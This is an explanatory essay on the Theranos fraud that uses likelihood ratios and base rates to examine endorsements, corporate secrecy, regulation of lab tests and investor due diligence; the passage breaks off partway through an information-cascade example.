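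Besides changing the logos, Holmes edited the conclusions of one report to add that Theranos analyzers gave "more accurate and precise results" than "gold standard" methods, according to Bloomberg's *Elizabeth Holmes deflects, regrets and laments over 6 days* (2021). She testified that this reflected the data in the document, but wished it "had been bolded that they were written by us". In testimony quoted by Good Morning America, she told jurors she had used the logos to convey that the work was done in partnership with the companies. She also said she had not hidden the change from Pfizer and showed the jury an email to support this, according to GDN Online.

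Even if Holmes was right about the partnership and the email, the reports misled their readers about who had reached the conclusions. Pfizer had its own scientists and no stake in Theranos, so its approval would have been strong evidence. Theranos could be expected to judge its own machine favorably whether or not it was good. A Walgreens executive who counted three independent endorsements, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have gone from 5 percent to 59 percent confidence in Theranos's claims. In fact, Pfizer's representative testified that Theranos had given oblique, deflective or evasive answers to technical questions, and that the two companies had no meaningful business after 2008.

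### The military claims

Holmes and Balwani told several investors that the Department of Defense had deployed Theranos technology on the battlefield, in Afghanistan and on medical evacuation helicopters. In 2010, Balwani had shown a Walgreens executive a prototype that he said was in use on military helicopters. In late 2013, he told a potential investor that the military supplied 75 percent of current revenue, although Theranos had no revenue that year. Another investor testified that Holmes and Balwani had claimed $200 million in past revenue from the Department of Defense, but the SEC found only about $300,000, from three contracts.

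Mattis, the general on the Theranos board, had commanded US forces in the Middle East until 2013. He testified that the military had never put the Edison into the field, installed it on an evacuation helicopter or used it to treat service members on the battlefield.

The claims had some basis. The Army used Theranos technology in a study of burn patients. A doctor with US Africa Command, Melissa Givens, had an Edison tested in Cameroon, Uganda and South Sudan, and wrote that it "seemed to function well in the environment". The defense used her emails to counter an internal Theranos message suggesting that the Edison would shut down at the temperatures the military required. Her comment is evidence that the machine could run in the heat, but it doesn't show that the results were accurate.

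Claims of military use sounded like proof because armed forces normally check equipment before they rely on it, so an investor who believed the claims could reasonably assume that experts had already checked the analyzers. Wade Miquelon, Walgreens' chief financial officer, recalled being told that the military was testing the analyzers on helicopters in Afghanistan but that the details were secret. He told the jury that a military pilot of a new technology was "impressive", according to Bloomberg.

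KRDO reports that Mattis first saw the machine when Holmes pricked his finger backstage before a speech in San Francisco. He was impressed but later told the court, "That didn't take the place of having the device prove itself" (George Herald (2021)). In 2013 he pushed for a pilot project on large Navy vessels, where crews would compare Theranos devices with the ones they already used for speed and accuracy. This was close to the method comparison that has a ratio of 20 in the table, but Good Morning America reports that the devices were never part of the pilot. Theranos also missed a 2014 deadline to deliver machines to the military. Edlin later helped ship some analyzers to a Special Operations base in Kentucky, but nobody from the company went there to help evaluate them.

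### The binder, the press and the board

Holmes had employees compile a binder for investors. It typically held legal documents, a cover letter from her, a slide presentation, reports on work with drug companies, financial projections and press articles. Prosecutors said that she had the military claim printed on the cover page.

Holmes wrote the letter, Balwani drafted the projections, and the company produced the slides and the drug-company reports. The articles, from *The Wall Street Journal*, *Wired* and *Fortune*, followed interviews with Holmes. *Wired*, for example, reported in April 2014 that Theranos could perform hundreds of tests with a pinprick and a drop of blood. An investor could easily take these materials for five separate kinds of support.

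A journalist who checks a claim before printing it can add independent evidence. The *Journal* reporter had tried the service, but the blood went to the company's laboratory, where a reporter could not see which machine tested it. Balwani discussed the *Fortune* article with investors without correcting its errors and remarked that it had helped the company's image. If an investor gave each of the five kinds of material a likelihood ratio of 3 and treated them as independent, a 5 percent belief would rise to 93 percent. Since Holmes and Balwani were behind nearly all of the material, it is more reasonable to count it once, which gives 14 percent, and even that is generous for a company's account of itself.

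The board seemed to offer another kind of assurance. In 2015 its members included Kissinger, Shultz, Mattis, former defense secretary William Perry, and former senators Sam Nunn and Bill Frist, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Theranos and CEO Elizabeth Holmes committed 'massive fraud,' SEC alleges*. Frist had been a surgeon, but none of the six had made a career in laboratory testing. Morningstar analyst Debbie Wang told the newspaper she did not think any of the investors or directors had "ever really dug into" the science.

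Mattis put $85,000 of his own money into Theranos, which suggests that his support was sincere. But he testified that he did not know the company was not using its own equipment for its tests, according to KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial*. A director who does not know which machines a laboratory uses will support the company just as warmly if its own machines don't work, so his presence on the board was evidence that Holmes was persuasive.

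The philosopher Alexander Mebius's argument in *Against 'instantaneous' expertise* (2022) implies that replacing the statesmen with scientists would have helped less than one might expect. He argues that experts know how past devices behaved, but nobody has experience with a device that has never been used. In his view, experts' knowledge can suggest that a new device might work, but only observing it in use can show that it does. His other example is vertebroplasty, in which doctors inject cement into a fractured bone to relieve pain. Many experts reported remarkable success, and by 2004 doctors were performing 24,000 of these procedures in the United States. In 2009, two clinical trials found that it worked no better than a sham operation.

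Those doctors were real experts who had used the technique themselves and had no need to copy one another. They could still share an error, because a patient who improves after a real operation might have improved just as much after a sham one. Endorsements from separate people can therefore fail to be independent in the sense that the multiplication requires. The doctors' extensive experience with the technique was not enough to show whether it worked, and the trials settled the question by adding a comparison.

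Mebius goes too far, however, when he concludes that past experience can never predict what a new technology will do. Someone who knows how hard it is to measure potassium in a damaged fingerstick sample has good reason to doubt, from the start, a machine that supposedly measures everything. Wang said that people in the testing industry had been very skeptical of Holmes because she lacked data. They couldn't know from experience what was inside the machine, but they could make a better initial estimate than the board of whether it worked.

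### The 2007 iPhone presentation

Some staged demonstrations have preceded products that worked. Steve Jobs presented Apple's first iPhone in San Francisco in January 2007, almost six months before it went on sale. The journalist Fred Vogelstein interviewed engineers who had worked on it and described the preparations in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2013. The prototypes crashed often and could not reliably play a whole song or video. The engineers found a sequence of tasks, which they called the "golden path", that the phone could usually complete. They also set it to show full signal strength whatever the real signal was, and Jobs had several phones on stage in case one ran out of memory.

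The audience could not have distinguished this prototype from a finished phone, so the presentation was weak evidence that Apple had one. But people had better reasons to believe that Apple would deliver. It had already sold millions of iPods and computers, and other companies were selling phones that could play music and send email. Suppose someone gave Apple an 80 percent chance beforehand, or odds of 4 to 1. A demonstration with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise those odds to 4.8 to 1, or about 83 percent, so nearly all of that confidence would come from the starting estimate.

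Jobs's claim was also different because he announced a phone that people could buy in June, whereas Holmes and Balwani said their machine was already testing patients. The iPhone on stage ran its software, so the audience saw some evidence that such a phone was possible, but an analyzer running a null protocol offered no comparable evidence about blood testing. Once the iPhone went on sale, any buyer could use its features in any order and see whether they worked.

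Apple's example also shows that staging is weak evidence of deceit. Companies rehearse their presentations and avoid known faults whether their products are good or bad. An observer learns more from what the company left out and whether the audience could have seen a failure.

### A quantum speed-up that disappeared

Theranos concealed which machines had run its blood tests. In a recent dispute over quantum computing, everyone agrees that the advertised machine ran but disagrees about what it contributed. In May 2025, researchers at the company Kipu Quantum published a paper claiming a "runtime quantum advantage". They used an IBM quantum processor with 156 qubits, its basic units of information, to search for good solutions to difficult optimization problems. They reported that their method was more than 3.5 times faster than simulated annealing, a standard search technique for ordinary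 computers, and up to 80 times faster than CPLEX, a commercial program.

In *AutoVerifier*, Du, Dinh and colleagues (2026) used this paper to test a system in which a language model breaks a technical paper into separate claims and compares them with other sources. The system found that the work had run on a real quantum processor, which no critic disputed. The evidence for the speed-up was much weaker. The factor of 80 was a single extreme case, and the median was between 5 and 7. The Kipu team had limited CPLEX to one processor thread. Their reported times for the quantum method, which ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 seconds, also left out about two seconds needed to translate each problem for the chip. Including the translation would make those runs about two to eleven times as long. The paper also left out about 1.65 seconds of start-up time for the ordinary method, but that was a smaller share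 of its typical total.

In a comparison published in October 2025, independent researchers timed the whole process, used stronger conventional programs and averaged over many problems, and the advantage disappeared.

Kipu's method uses an ordinary computer before and after the quantum step. In a simpler check, researchers at D-Wave, a rival quantum-computing company, replaced the quantum step with a trivial calculation on an ordinary computer and got solutions of comparable quality. If good solutions appear about as often without the quantum processor as with it, they are almost no evidence that the processor helps (their likelihood ratio is near 1). D-Wave had a commercial reason to publish this result, but other researchers can repeat the check.

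The four other papers that also supported Kipu count for much less than four independent confirmations, because Kipu researchers led all four and each included at least four of the original paper's six authors. All six worked for Kipu, which had begun selling the method through IBM two months before the original paper appeared, and they declared no competing interests in it.

Du and colleagues had no expertise in quantum computing, and they report only this one case. Their system ran no new experiments, so its conclusion is only as reliable as the published comparisons it found. Some of the strongest evidence, though, comes from Kipu itself, which had little reason to publish unfavorable results about its own product unless they were true. In March 2026, the company's researchers and a co-author from IBM published a benchmark in which they acknowledged that conventional programs "reach or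 surpass" Kipu's method.

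## Secrecy and unpublished results

Other researchers could test Kipu's quantum speed-up because the company had published its method and timings. Theranos published almost nothing about its blood tests while it was selling them. Many sound companies publish just as little, so secrecy is a useful warning sign only to the extent that dishonest companies are more secretive than honest ones.

### Ioannidis and stealth research

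Eight months before Carreyrou's first article, John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, objected to this silence in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *Stealth research* (2015) listed the outlets that had covered Theranos, including *The Wall Street Journal*, *Fortune* and *Forbes*, and noted that the company's technology was absent from the peer-reviewed literature. On January 5, 2015, Ioannidis searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for the company's name. He found two articles co-written by Theranos employees, both on unrelated subjects.

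Stealth research is Ioannidis's term for developing a technology without publishing results that other scientists can examine. Specialists question a paper's methods before a journal accepts it, and other laboratories can try to repeat the work after it appears. He argued that without those steps, outsiders must rely on corporate announcements and press coverage, and can hardly tell a brilliant idea from an empty one. In a passage quoted by The Stanford Daily, he wrote that stealth research "creates total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted".

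Ioannidis complained that evidence was missing, but he allowed that the ideas might be brilliant. Theranos's lawyers still tried to persuade him to recant or soften his criticism, arguing that the company was obtaining FDA approval.

After the collapse, Ioannidis said in MedCity News' *Health unicorns' valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds* (2019) that peer review would have made the problems "clear early on". That is probably too confident, because reviewers read a manuscript but do not visit the laboratory. If staff had deleted awkward readings before writing the paper, as Cheung saw a colleague do before testing a patient's blood, the reviewers might not have noticed.

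Publishing earlier would have helped by tying Theranos to specific claims. The company's engineers eventually published a paper on the miniLab in *Bioengineering & Translational Medicine* in January 2018. They reported good agreement with FDA-cleared devices for a few assays, including a cholesterol panel and a herpes antibody test. Anyone who had read such a paper in 2013 could have compared its short list of assays with the hundreds that Holmes was advertising.

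### What health companies publish

Ioannidis wanted to know whether Theranos was an exception. In a 2019 study in the *European Journal of Clinical Investigation*, he, Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan examined 47 health "unicorns", companies that had reached valuations of at least $1 billion. Eighteen were still private, and 29 had "exited", usually by going public or selling themselves to a larger company. They took their list from the data company CB Insights, searched PubMed for papers that each company had helped to write, and called a paper highly cited if it had at least 50 citations.

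| | Still private | Exited |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 18 | 29 |
| Papers | 425 | 413 |
| Highly cited papers | 34 (8%) | 47 (11%) |
| Companies with no highly cited paper | 10 | 12 |

The number of papers varied widely between companies. According to Muoio, in *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data*, Outcome Health, GuaHao and the insurer Oscar Health had none. The genetic-testing company 23andMe had 107, of which 16 were highly cited. That is a quarter of the private group's papers and almost half of its highly cited ones.

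The researchers found no significant correlation between a company's valuation and its publications. This suggests that investors did not pay much more for companies with published evidence, but the sample included only 47 companies. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest link between publishing and valuation.

A count of papers is also a crude measure of whether a technology works. Recent papers have had little time to collect 50 citations, and some of these companies had no scientific claim to publish. Outcome Health, for example, sold advertising on screens in doctors' offices. Racquel Bracken, an investor at Venrock, objected that the sample leaned toward technology companies and away from biology. Cahan replied that fewer than a third of the companies were in digital health.

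Individual companies in the study show that publication records only loosely predict a drug's success. *What's behind sky-high valuations of biopharma startups?* (MedCity News, 2019) reports that Enobia had published nothing when Alexion agreed to buy it in 2011 for up to $1.08 billion, yet its drug for a rare bone disease later won FDA approval. Stemcentrx had 16 papers when AbbVie bought it in a deal worth up to about $10 billion, but its main cancer drug failed in trials. Acerta Pharma had one highly cited paper, and some of the laboratory data behind its leukemia drug turned out to be fabricated, but the drug still won approval based on its clinical trials.

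Later research found similar gaps in a newer industry. Several start-ups sell software that is supposed to detect illnesses such as depression or Parkinson's disease from a recording of someone's voice. Developers train this software on recordings of people whose diagnoses they know, so its accuracy depends heavily on those recordings. *Voice is the New Blood* (Blatter, Gallois and colleagues, 2025) examined the websites of 25 such companies as they stood in early 2023. Thirteen advertised their accuracy, one as "up to 92%". Seventeen gave no information about their training recordings, and only one described in detail how it had collected them. The study excluded blog posts and linked academic papers, so its counts reflect how the companies market themselves and may overstate how much they conceal.

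For *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, Yuhan, Swain and colleagues (2026) approached 27 voice companies and interviewed representatives of 11. Several said they kept their data proprietary. The researchers describe an error that such secrecy can hide. If a company records its patients in a clinic and its healthy volunteers at home, the software can learn to recognize the room or the microphone and still score well on the company's own data. An outsider who cannot examine or replace those recordings cannot detect the mistake, and the company may not have noticed it either.

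### The case for secrecy

A start-up's method may be the only valuable thing it owns. The law protects a trade secret only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and publication ends the protection for whatever it discloses. A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention, normally for 20 years from the filing date, but the inventor must publish a description that a skilled person could follow. Larger competitors can read that description and look for a way around the patent. In many countries, an inventor who publishes before filing loses the right to patent the invention, so even a company that intends to publish may have to wait.

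Cristea, Cahan and Ioannidis acknowledged that publishing takes scientists away from the product and that reviewers may resist an unfamiliar idea. The voice companies also work in a field with no agreed standard for collecting recordings. As Blatter and colleagues point out, a company that describes its data invites criticism that its silent rivals avoid, and it has little reason to expect more investment in return. Some secrecy also protects patients, because people can be identified by their voices. One representative told Yuhan and colleagues that a company that shares recordings could be partly responsible if the recipient leaks them. The same person also feared that competitors would overtake the company's research, so it is hard to tell how much of the caution was about privacy.

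Investors add that they can check a technology in private. Robert Nelsen of ARCH Venture Partners, which backs biotechnology companies, told MedCity News that he prefers such companies to stay secret from the public for as long as possible. Before investing, ARCH asks leading scientists for their opinions and does not pay them, to reduce bias. But Nelsen called secrecy toward ARCH a "blinking red light" and said it was one reason the firm had turned Theranos down. In principle, a private review can go deeper than peer review because an investor can demand raw data and visit the laboratory.

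These are good reasons for a young company to say little about its methods. They are weaker once it sells a medical test, because patients and doctors rely on the results but cannot see what the company showed investors in confidence. Mike Pellini, a former head of the diagnostics company Foundation Medicine, accepted stealth research in a company's earliest days but expected most companies to produce peer-reviewed papers as they matured. Theranos had been operating for ten years when it began offering tests to the public.

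Many companies in metabolomics, the measurement of large numbers of small molecules in blood and other fluids, have made peer-reviewed papers part of their business strategy, according to Ala-Korpela and Davey Smith (2016) in *Metabolic profiling*. They argue that independent validation brings a commercial benefit that patents alone cannot, because good papers are "hard to copy or buy". Researchers who use these companies' measurements in their own studies want evidence that the measurements are sound, and they are more likely to ask for it than the shoppers who bought Theranos tests at Walgreens were.

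### Proving a result without revealing the method

A company can keep its method secret and still let outsiders measure its results, for example in a blinded method comparison. An outside laboratory could take a fingerstick sample and a venous sample from each of 60 patients. It would test the venous samples itself and bring the fingerstick samples, labeled with random codes, to the company's sealed machine. An observer would make sure nobody sent the blood to a third-party analyzer. The company would hand over its results before learning which patient each code stood for.

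Both sides would agree on the pass mark beforehand. Suppose the machine passes if no more than 6 of the 60 results differ from the laboratory's by over 10 percent. A good machine that exceeds that limit on an average of 5 percent of its results would pass about 97 percent of the time. A poor one that exceeds it on 30 percent would pass about once in 5,000 attempts.

The laboratory should also choose the assays, and more than one, because a single assay would not test the claim that one machine could run nearly everything. The Theranos menu had more than 200 tests, and the Edison ran at most 12 of them. If the laboratory had picked 10 tests at random from that menu, the Edison could have attempted fewer than one on average. The laboratory should also pick the machine from those in daily use, so that the company cannot prepare an unusually good one.

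Competitors would have learned from a blinded comparison how much blood Theranos needed, how long its machine took and how accurate it was, all of which the company was already advertising. A company can therefore reasonably withhold a design to protect a trade secret, but that is a poor reason to refuse a blinded comparison. The voice companies could be tested the same way. A hospital could record patients and healthy people in the same rooms on the same phones, then send a company the recordings without the diagnoses.

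### Laboratory-developed tests and the FDA

A regulator can also examine a company's evidence without making the company's method public. A manufacturer that wants to sell a new blood test to many laboratories generally has to give the FDA data on how well the test performs, and the agency publishes a summary of the evidence if it clears the test. Laboratory-developed tests have historically not gone through this review. The rules that CMS enforces require the laboratory to establish a test's accuracy and precision itself. Inspectors can look at its records later, but the laboratory does not have to publish the data.

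Holmes and Balwani relied on this gap when they told investors that Theranos was seeking FDA approval voluntarily, although FDA officials had told them otherwise, according to the SEC. The company's plans fitted the category poorly, because tests run on analyzers in hundreds of stores are hard to describe as the work of a single laboratory. In 2015, FDA inspectors concluded that the nanotainer, which Theranos was shipping between states, was a medical device that needed clearance. Investors who relied on the word "voluntarily" could have asked to see the company's letters from the FDA.

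The FDA later tried to close the gap. It had long claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests but had mostly chosen not to use it, except for some higher-risk kinds such as genetic tests sold directly to consumers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)*. Congress considered but did not pass the VALID Act, which would have created a new system for regulating all such tests. In May 2024 the FDA issued its own rule, which defined these tests as medical devices even "when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". Most laboratories would have had to comply in stages over four years.

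Laboratories and health-care organizations opposed the rule. A coalition that included the blood-bank association AABB argued that it could burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and compromise patient care, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). On March 31, 2025, Sean Jordan, a federal district judge in eastern Texas, struck down the rule, finding that the FDA had exceeded its legal authority. The agency did not appeal, and on September 19 it restored the earlier text of its regulations.

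A company that designs its own tests and runs them in its own laboratory can therefore still sell them without showing the FDA its accuracy data. In June 2026 Congressman Neal Dunn introduced a bill that would confirm CMS, rather than the FDA, as the overseer of these tests. ASCP's *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026) reports that the bill would also require CMS to create a public database of the tests' performance and validation. This would address much of Ioannidis's complaint, because a laboratory could disclose how well its test performs without explaining how it works, though the database's value would depend on whether anyone checked the numbers. In July 2026 Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) still advised companies to prepare in case Congress or CMS adopted a more formal system.

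### Moderna

Moderna, a biotechnology company founded in Massachusetts in 2010, once resembled Theranos in several ways. It had raised a great deal of money on the promise of treating many diseases with messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making a protein. In February 2016 an editorial in *Nature Biotechnology* criticized Moderna for publishing little about its technology and compared it with Theranos. That September Damian Garde of the health-news site STAT described it as a secretive company that had lost several senior scientists and was struggling with its most ambitious projects.

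Some of this criticism was justified. Moderna had hoped to treat inherited diseases with repeated doses of messenger RNA, but in January 2017 STAT reported that safety problems had delayed its leading treatment of this kind. The company put more effort into vaccines, which need only one or two small doses. It also began to publish more, including early results in 2017 from human trials of influenza vaccines. It still had no approved product when it went public in December 2018, in what was then the largest stock-market debut by a biotechnology company.

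Moderna then tested its Covid-19 vaccine in a trial of more than 30,000 volunteers in 2020. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo, and neither they nor the staff treating them knew who had received which. Moderna published the trial's full plan in September, before it had the results. In the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group fell ill with Covid-19, against 11 in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented about 94 percent of cases (1 − 11 ÷ 185 = 0.94). The FDA authorized the vaccine for emergency use that December.

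In 2016 outsiders had little evidence for or against Moderna, and they could not tell from its secrecy whether messenger RNA would work. The trial settled the question for this vaccine, so nobody had to rely on the company's earlier statements. The volunteers also knew that the vaccine was unproven. Theranos never put its analyzers through a comparable test before using them on patients, and it sold results to customers who believed that its tests worked.

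### How much secrecy says about fraud

Suppose 1 percent of companies are fraudulent. Suppose also that 90 percent of the fraudulent ones and 40 percent of the sound ones are secretive. Among 10,000 companies, 100 are frauds, and 90 of those are secretive. Of the 9,900 sound companies, 3,960 are secretive. The chance that a secretive company is a fraud is therefore

90 ÷ (90 + 3,960) = 2.2 percent.

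Secrecy has more than doubled the probability of fraud, but about 98 of every 100 secretive companies are still honest. People who remember that 90 percent of frauds are secretive can easily mistake that figure for the chance that a secretive company is a fraud.

The result depends heavily on how common the behavior is among sound companies. In the 2019 study, 22 of 47 companies had no highly cited paper, so publishing little may be about as common as in the example. Refusing to show a serious investor the data in private is probably much rarer. The table compares several kinds of secrecy, using invented percentages and the same 1 percent starting rate.

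| Behavior | Share of fraudulent companies | Share of sound companies | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes little, in a field where most companies do the same | 90% | 80% | 1.1% |
| Publishes little, in a mixed field | 90% | 40% | 2.2% |
| Publishes little, in a field where most companies publish | 90% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Refuses investors private access to its data | 60% | 3% | 17% |

These results also depend on the starting rate. If 10 percent of companies were fraudulent, the 2.2 percent in the second row would become 20 percent. The figures cover only fraud, and many more start-ups are honestly wrong about what their technology can do. A low probability of fraud is therefore no reason to believe a claim that nobody outside the company has tested.

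Theranos makes secrecy look more revealing than it is, partly because people now know how the story ended. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it ended, giving different groups different endings. People who heard an ending tended to judge it more likely, based on the facts in the account, than people who heard none. This tendency is called hindsight bias. Before October 2015, Theranos's secrecy was also consistent with having a valuable invention to protect, and many people read it that way.

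Selection also distorts the evidence. People study Theranos because it was a fraud, and a collection of famous frauds can show only how often frauds are secretive. It includes no sound companies, so it can't be used to estimate the 40 percent in the calculation. Secretive companies that succeed become known for their products, and most that fail close without attracting attention. Moderna is a selected case too. People cite it because its vaccine worked, but one success does not show that secrecy is harmless.

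A fairer test would start with a list of companies drawn up before anyone knew their outcomes. The 2019 study provides one, based on valuations from November 2017. Outcome Health had no papers, and in 2023 a jury convicted its former leaders of fraud. They had charged clients for advertising that the company did not deliver, which no scientific paper would have exposed. 23andMe, which had the most papers, filed for bankruptcy in 2025 after its business declined. These two cases also stand out because of how they ended, so measuring how well secrecy predicts fraud would require following every company on the list.

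## Why investors and partners did not check

Most of the people who backed Theranos were not professional biotechnology investors. ARCH Venture Partners, a firm that does invest in biotechnology, turned Theranos down partly because of its secrecy. Many of the backers asked questions first, as did Walgreens and Safeway, but they mostly asked Holmes and Balwani and relied on their answers.

### Who invested and who declined

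In 2018 Carreyrou obtained sealed court documents that showed who had supplied the $700 million. *How to Lose $700 Million, Theranos-Style* (Marinova, 2018) lists the amounts.

| Investor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Walton family (Walmart) | $150 million |
| Rupert Murdoch | $125 million |
| Family of Betsy DeVos, later secretary of education | $100 million |
| Cox family (media) | $100 million |
| Partner Fund Management, an investment firm | $96 million |
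| Shareholders who invested through venture funds | $70 million |
| Five other wealthy individuals and families | $82 million |

Individuals and families supplied about $557 million of this, or 77 percent. Venture capital had mattered more in the early years. Tim Draper, a venture capitalist and former neighbor of Holmes, put in $1 million, and his firm added $500,000.

Investors who specialized in medicine were harder to persuade. In 2004 Holmes pitched her idea to MedVenture Associates, a medical technology investor. She spoke grandly about changing mankind but gave no technical details, according to Fierce Biotech's *Theranos jumps the gun on innovation, pushes proprietary tech without proof*. GV, Google's venture capital arm, considered Theranos more than once and passed in 2013. Its head, Bill Maris, later complained of "so much hand-waving" that the firm could not understand the technology.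 GV sent a member of its life-science team to take a test at a Walgreens, and Maris said the visit made it easy to see that something might be wrong.

Partner Fund Management invested in Theranos after two months of due diligence. *Unsealed Investor Suit Alleges Specific Lies by Theranos* (Parloff, 2016) reports the firm's allegation that, during those months, Holmes and Balwani claimed that tests on Theranos's own technology covered 99.9 percent of all laboratory requests and that only 1 or 2 percent of tests still needed a needle in the arm. Theranos replied that most of the statements cited in the lawsuit were made after the firm invested, and it settled the case in 2017.

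Investors and partners could probably have exposed the claim about needles by sending a few people Theranos did not recognize to Walgreens for blood tests. Theranos later said it had performed 57 percent of customers' tests from a fingerstick in the last quarter of 2014.

### Pfizer's review

Pfizer examined Theranos in 2008 while looking for tools to use in clinical trials. According to BioSpace's *Pfizer Scientist*, Pfizer's director of diagnostics, Shane Weber, read a Theranos study and the company's patent information, spoke to Holmes by phone and sent follow-up questions. In the study, which concerned cancer patients, Theranos claimed "superior performance" and "excellent" accuracy for its own systems.

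Weber later told the jury that he had found the answers evasive. In a report quoted by Redwood City Pulse, he concluded that Theranos was of no diagnostic or clinical interest to Pfizer at that time. He could reach this view without testing the machine because a company with good data can normally answer technical questions about it.

Pfizer, GV, ARCH and MedVenture all turned Theranos down for similar reasons, which suggests that experts were not fooled. But they made their decisions privately, so the families who invested in 2014 learned nothing from them. Maris explained GV's decision only in October 2015, the month of Carreyrou's first article, according to Business Insider's *Bill Maris* (2015). Holmes had put Pfizer's logo on a favorable report, which gave investors a misleading account of the company's position that a call to Pfizer would have corrected.

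Others would have learned little from even a public refusal unless it gave reasons. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 900 investors by Paul Gompers and colleagues, which found that venture firms consider about 100 companies for every one they back. If a firm declines 95 percent of good companies and 99.9 percent of bad ones, a bad company is only 1.05 times as likely to be refused as a good one (0.999 ÷ 0.95), so a refusal is almost worthless as a warning. Weber's report was much more informative because it explained what Theranos had failed to answer.

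### Walgreens and the fear of losing the deal

Walgreens had better access to experts than most of the investors did. It brought in Johns Hopkins University to help evaluate the technology, and in the spring of 2011, after the first contract, Holmes took a machine and binders of data there. A Hopkins scientist told her his researchers needed the device in their own laboratory to verify it, according to California Healthline's *Beginning Days Of Walgreens-Theranos Partnership In The Spotlight*.

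Holmes and Balwani agreed to send a device but never did, according to *Where the Walgreens-Theranos partnership went wrong* in Becker's Hospital Review. Jay Rosan, a Walgreens executive, eventually obtained a prototype with test kits. It reported results such as "high" or "low" instead of numbers, which made it hard to compare with commercial tests because nobody could calculate a percentage bias.

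Becker's reports that Walgreens went ahead because it feared Theranos would sign with a competitor. According to Retail Dive, drugstore chains, including Walgreens' rival CVS, were looking to health care for growth. Theranos could have taken its business to any chain that didn't insist on a laboratory test, but if every chain had insisted, it would have had to supply the device or give up on drugstores. Each chain therefore had a reason not to insist, even though testing the device would have protected them all.

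By late 2013 Walgreens had a contract with Theranos and a strong bargaining position, since Theranos had only a few months' cash left. Walgreens could have made further payments depend on a comparison of Theranos's results with those of an established method. Instead, it agreed to pay part of a $100 million "innovation fee" early. The SEC alleges that Walgreens would not have done so if it had known that third-party analyzers ran most of the tests. Walgreens reportedly spent more than $140 million on the partnership.

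Safeway's general counsel did ask about a rumor that the analyzers had technical problems. According to the SEC, Holmes and Balwani replied that the analyzers had none and could perform 90 percent of the tests doctors usually ordered. The question was a good one, but Holmes and Balwani had the most to lose from answering it honestly.

### Access on Holmes's terms

Lisa Peterson handled the Theranos investment for RDV, the office that manages the DeVos family's money. She told jurors that Holmes was "hand-picking five or six private families", and BNN Bloomberg reports that Holmes wanted to avoid larger investment firms that might press her to go public. A large firm might also have employed people who could question her about assays.

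When RDV invested in the fall of 2014, it believed that drug companies had validated the technology and that the military was using it, according to The Almanac. Under cross-examination, RDV's Peterson admitted to a fear of missing out. Financial Advisor quotes her as saying her office worried that if it probed too deeply into the Walgreens partnership, "we wouldn't be invited back to invest". Newser's *Rep Says Elizabeth Holmes Conned Betsy DeVos' Family* reports that RDV did not consult outside scientists or regulatory experts partly because it did not want to "upset Elizabeth".

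The defense argued that RDV had failed to investigate Theranos properly. Peterson answered that RDV had asked questions and received satisfactory answers, which differed from what emerged later. Both accounts can be true, because RDV did plenty of work, including a long visit to Theranos and a fingerstick test there, but Holmes controlled nearly everything it examined.

A call to Walgreens would have been especially useful that fall, because in August 2014 Walgreens and Theranos had discussed cutting the number of new stores planned for 2015 from 500 to 200. Safeway and Theranos had stopped communicating by that August, yet Balwani told investors that the service would open in more than 100 Safeway stores in January.

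### Following earlier investors

People can also save themselves work by trusting someone who has already invested, but if the earlier investors did the same, nobody has checked the company. Aran and Packin call this "proxy due diligence", a term they trace to Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark. Gurley warned in 2016 that new investors were treating well-known firms' investment in a start-up as proof of its quality.

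The families who backed Theranos were connected too. Daniel Mosley, a lawyer whose clients included Kissinger, invested in the company and introduced several of the families to it. Their decisions to invest were therefore weaker evidence than if each family had found Theranos independently.

Experienced venture firms made a similar mistake with FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had raised more than $2 billion. It collapsed in 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. Sequoia Capital, which invested $214 million, said it had a rigorous process but did not uncover FTX's improper ties to Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also founded. Tiger Global hired the consulting firm Bain & Company to do due diligence before it invested $38 million. Aran and Packin conclude that FTX's investors concentrated on technology and market potential and neglected the risk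 of fraud. The investors' expertise helped little because many of the warning signs were in FTX's bookkeeping and controls.

### How an information cascade works

People who copy each other can all be wrong, even when everyone is rational and honest. In an information cascade, people follow earlier decisions whatever their own evidence suggests, because those decisions seem to outweigh it. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory in 1992.

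Suppose a company is equally likely to be good or bad, and investors consider it one at a time. Each has an independent private signal, such as the opinion of a scientist they know, which is right two times in three. Each investor sees all earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. Investors back the company if they think it is more likely to be good than bad, and follow their own signal if the odds are even.

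A favorable signal is twice as likely for a good company as for a bad one (2/3 ÷ 1/3), so it doubles the odds that the company is good. The first investor follows their own signal. The second does too, because a signal that conflicts with the first investor's choice makes the odds even. The third can therefore infer both earlier signals from the first two investors' choices. If both invested, the odds that the company is good are 2 × 2 = 4 to 1. If the third investor's own signal is unfavorable, the odds fall to 2 to 1, so the third still invests.

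From then on, decisions add no information. The fourth investor knows that the third would have invested whichever signal they received, so the odds before the fourth's own signal are still 4 to 1. The same is true for the hundredth investor, so a company with 100 backers has only two signals' worth of evidence behind it.

For a bad company, the first two investors can go three ways:

| First two signals | Probability | Result |
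|---|---|---|
| Both favorable | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Everyone after them invests |
| Both unfavorable | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Everyone after them declines |
| One of each | 4/9 | The signals cancel, and the next two investors start again |

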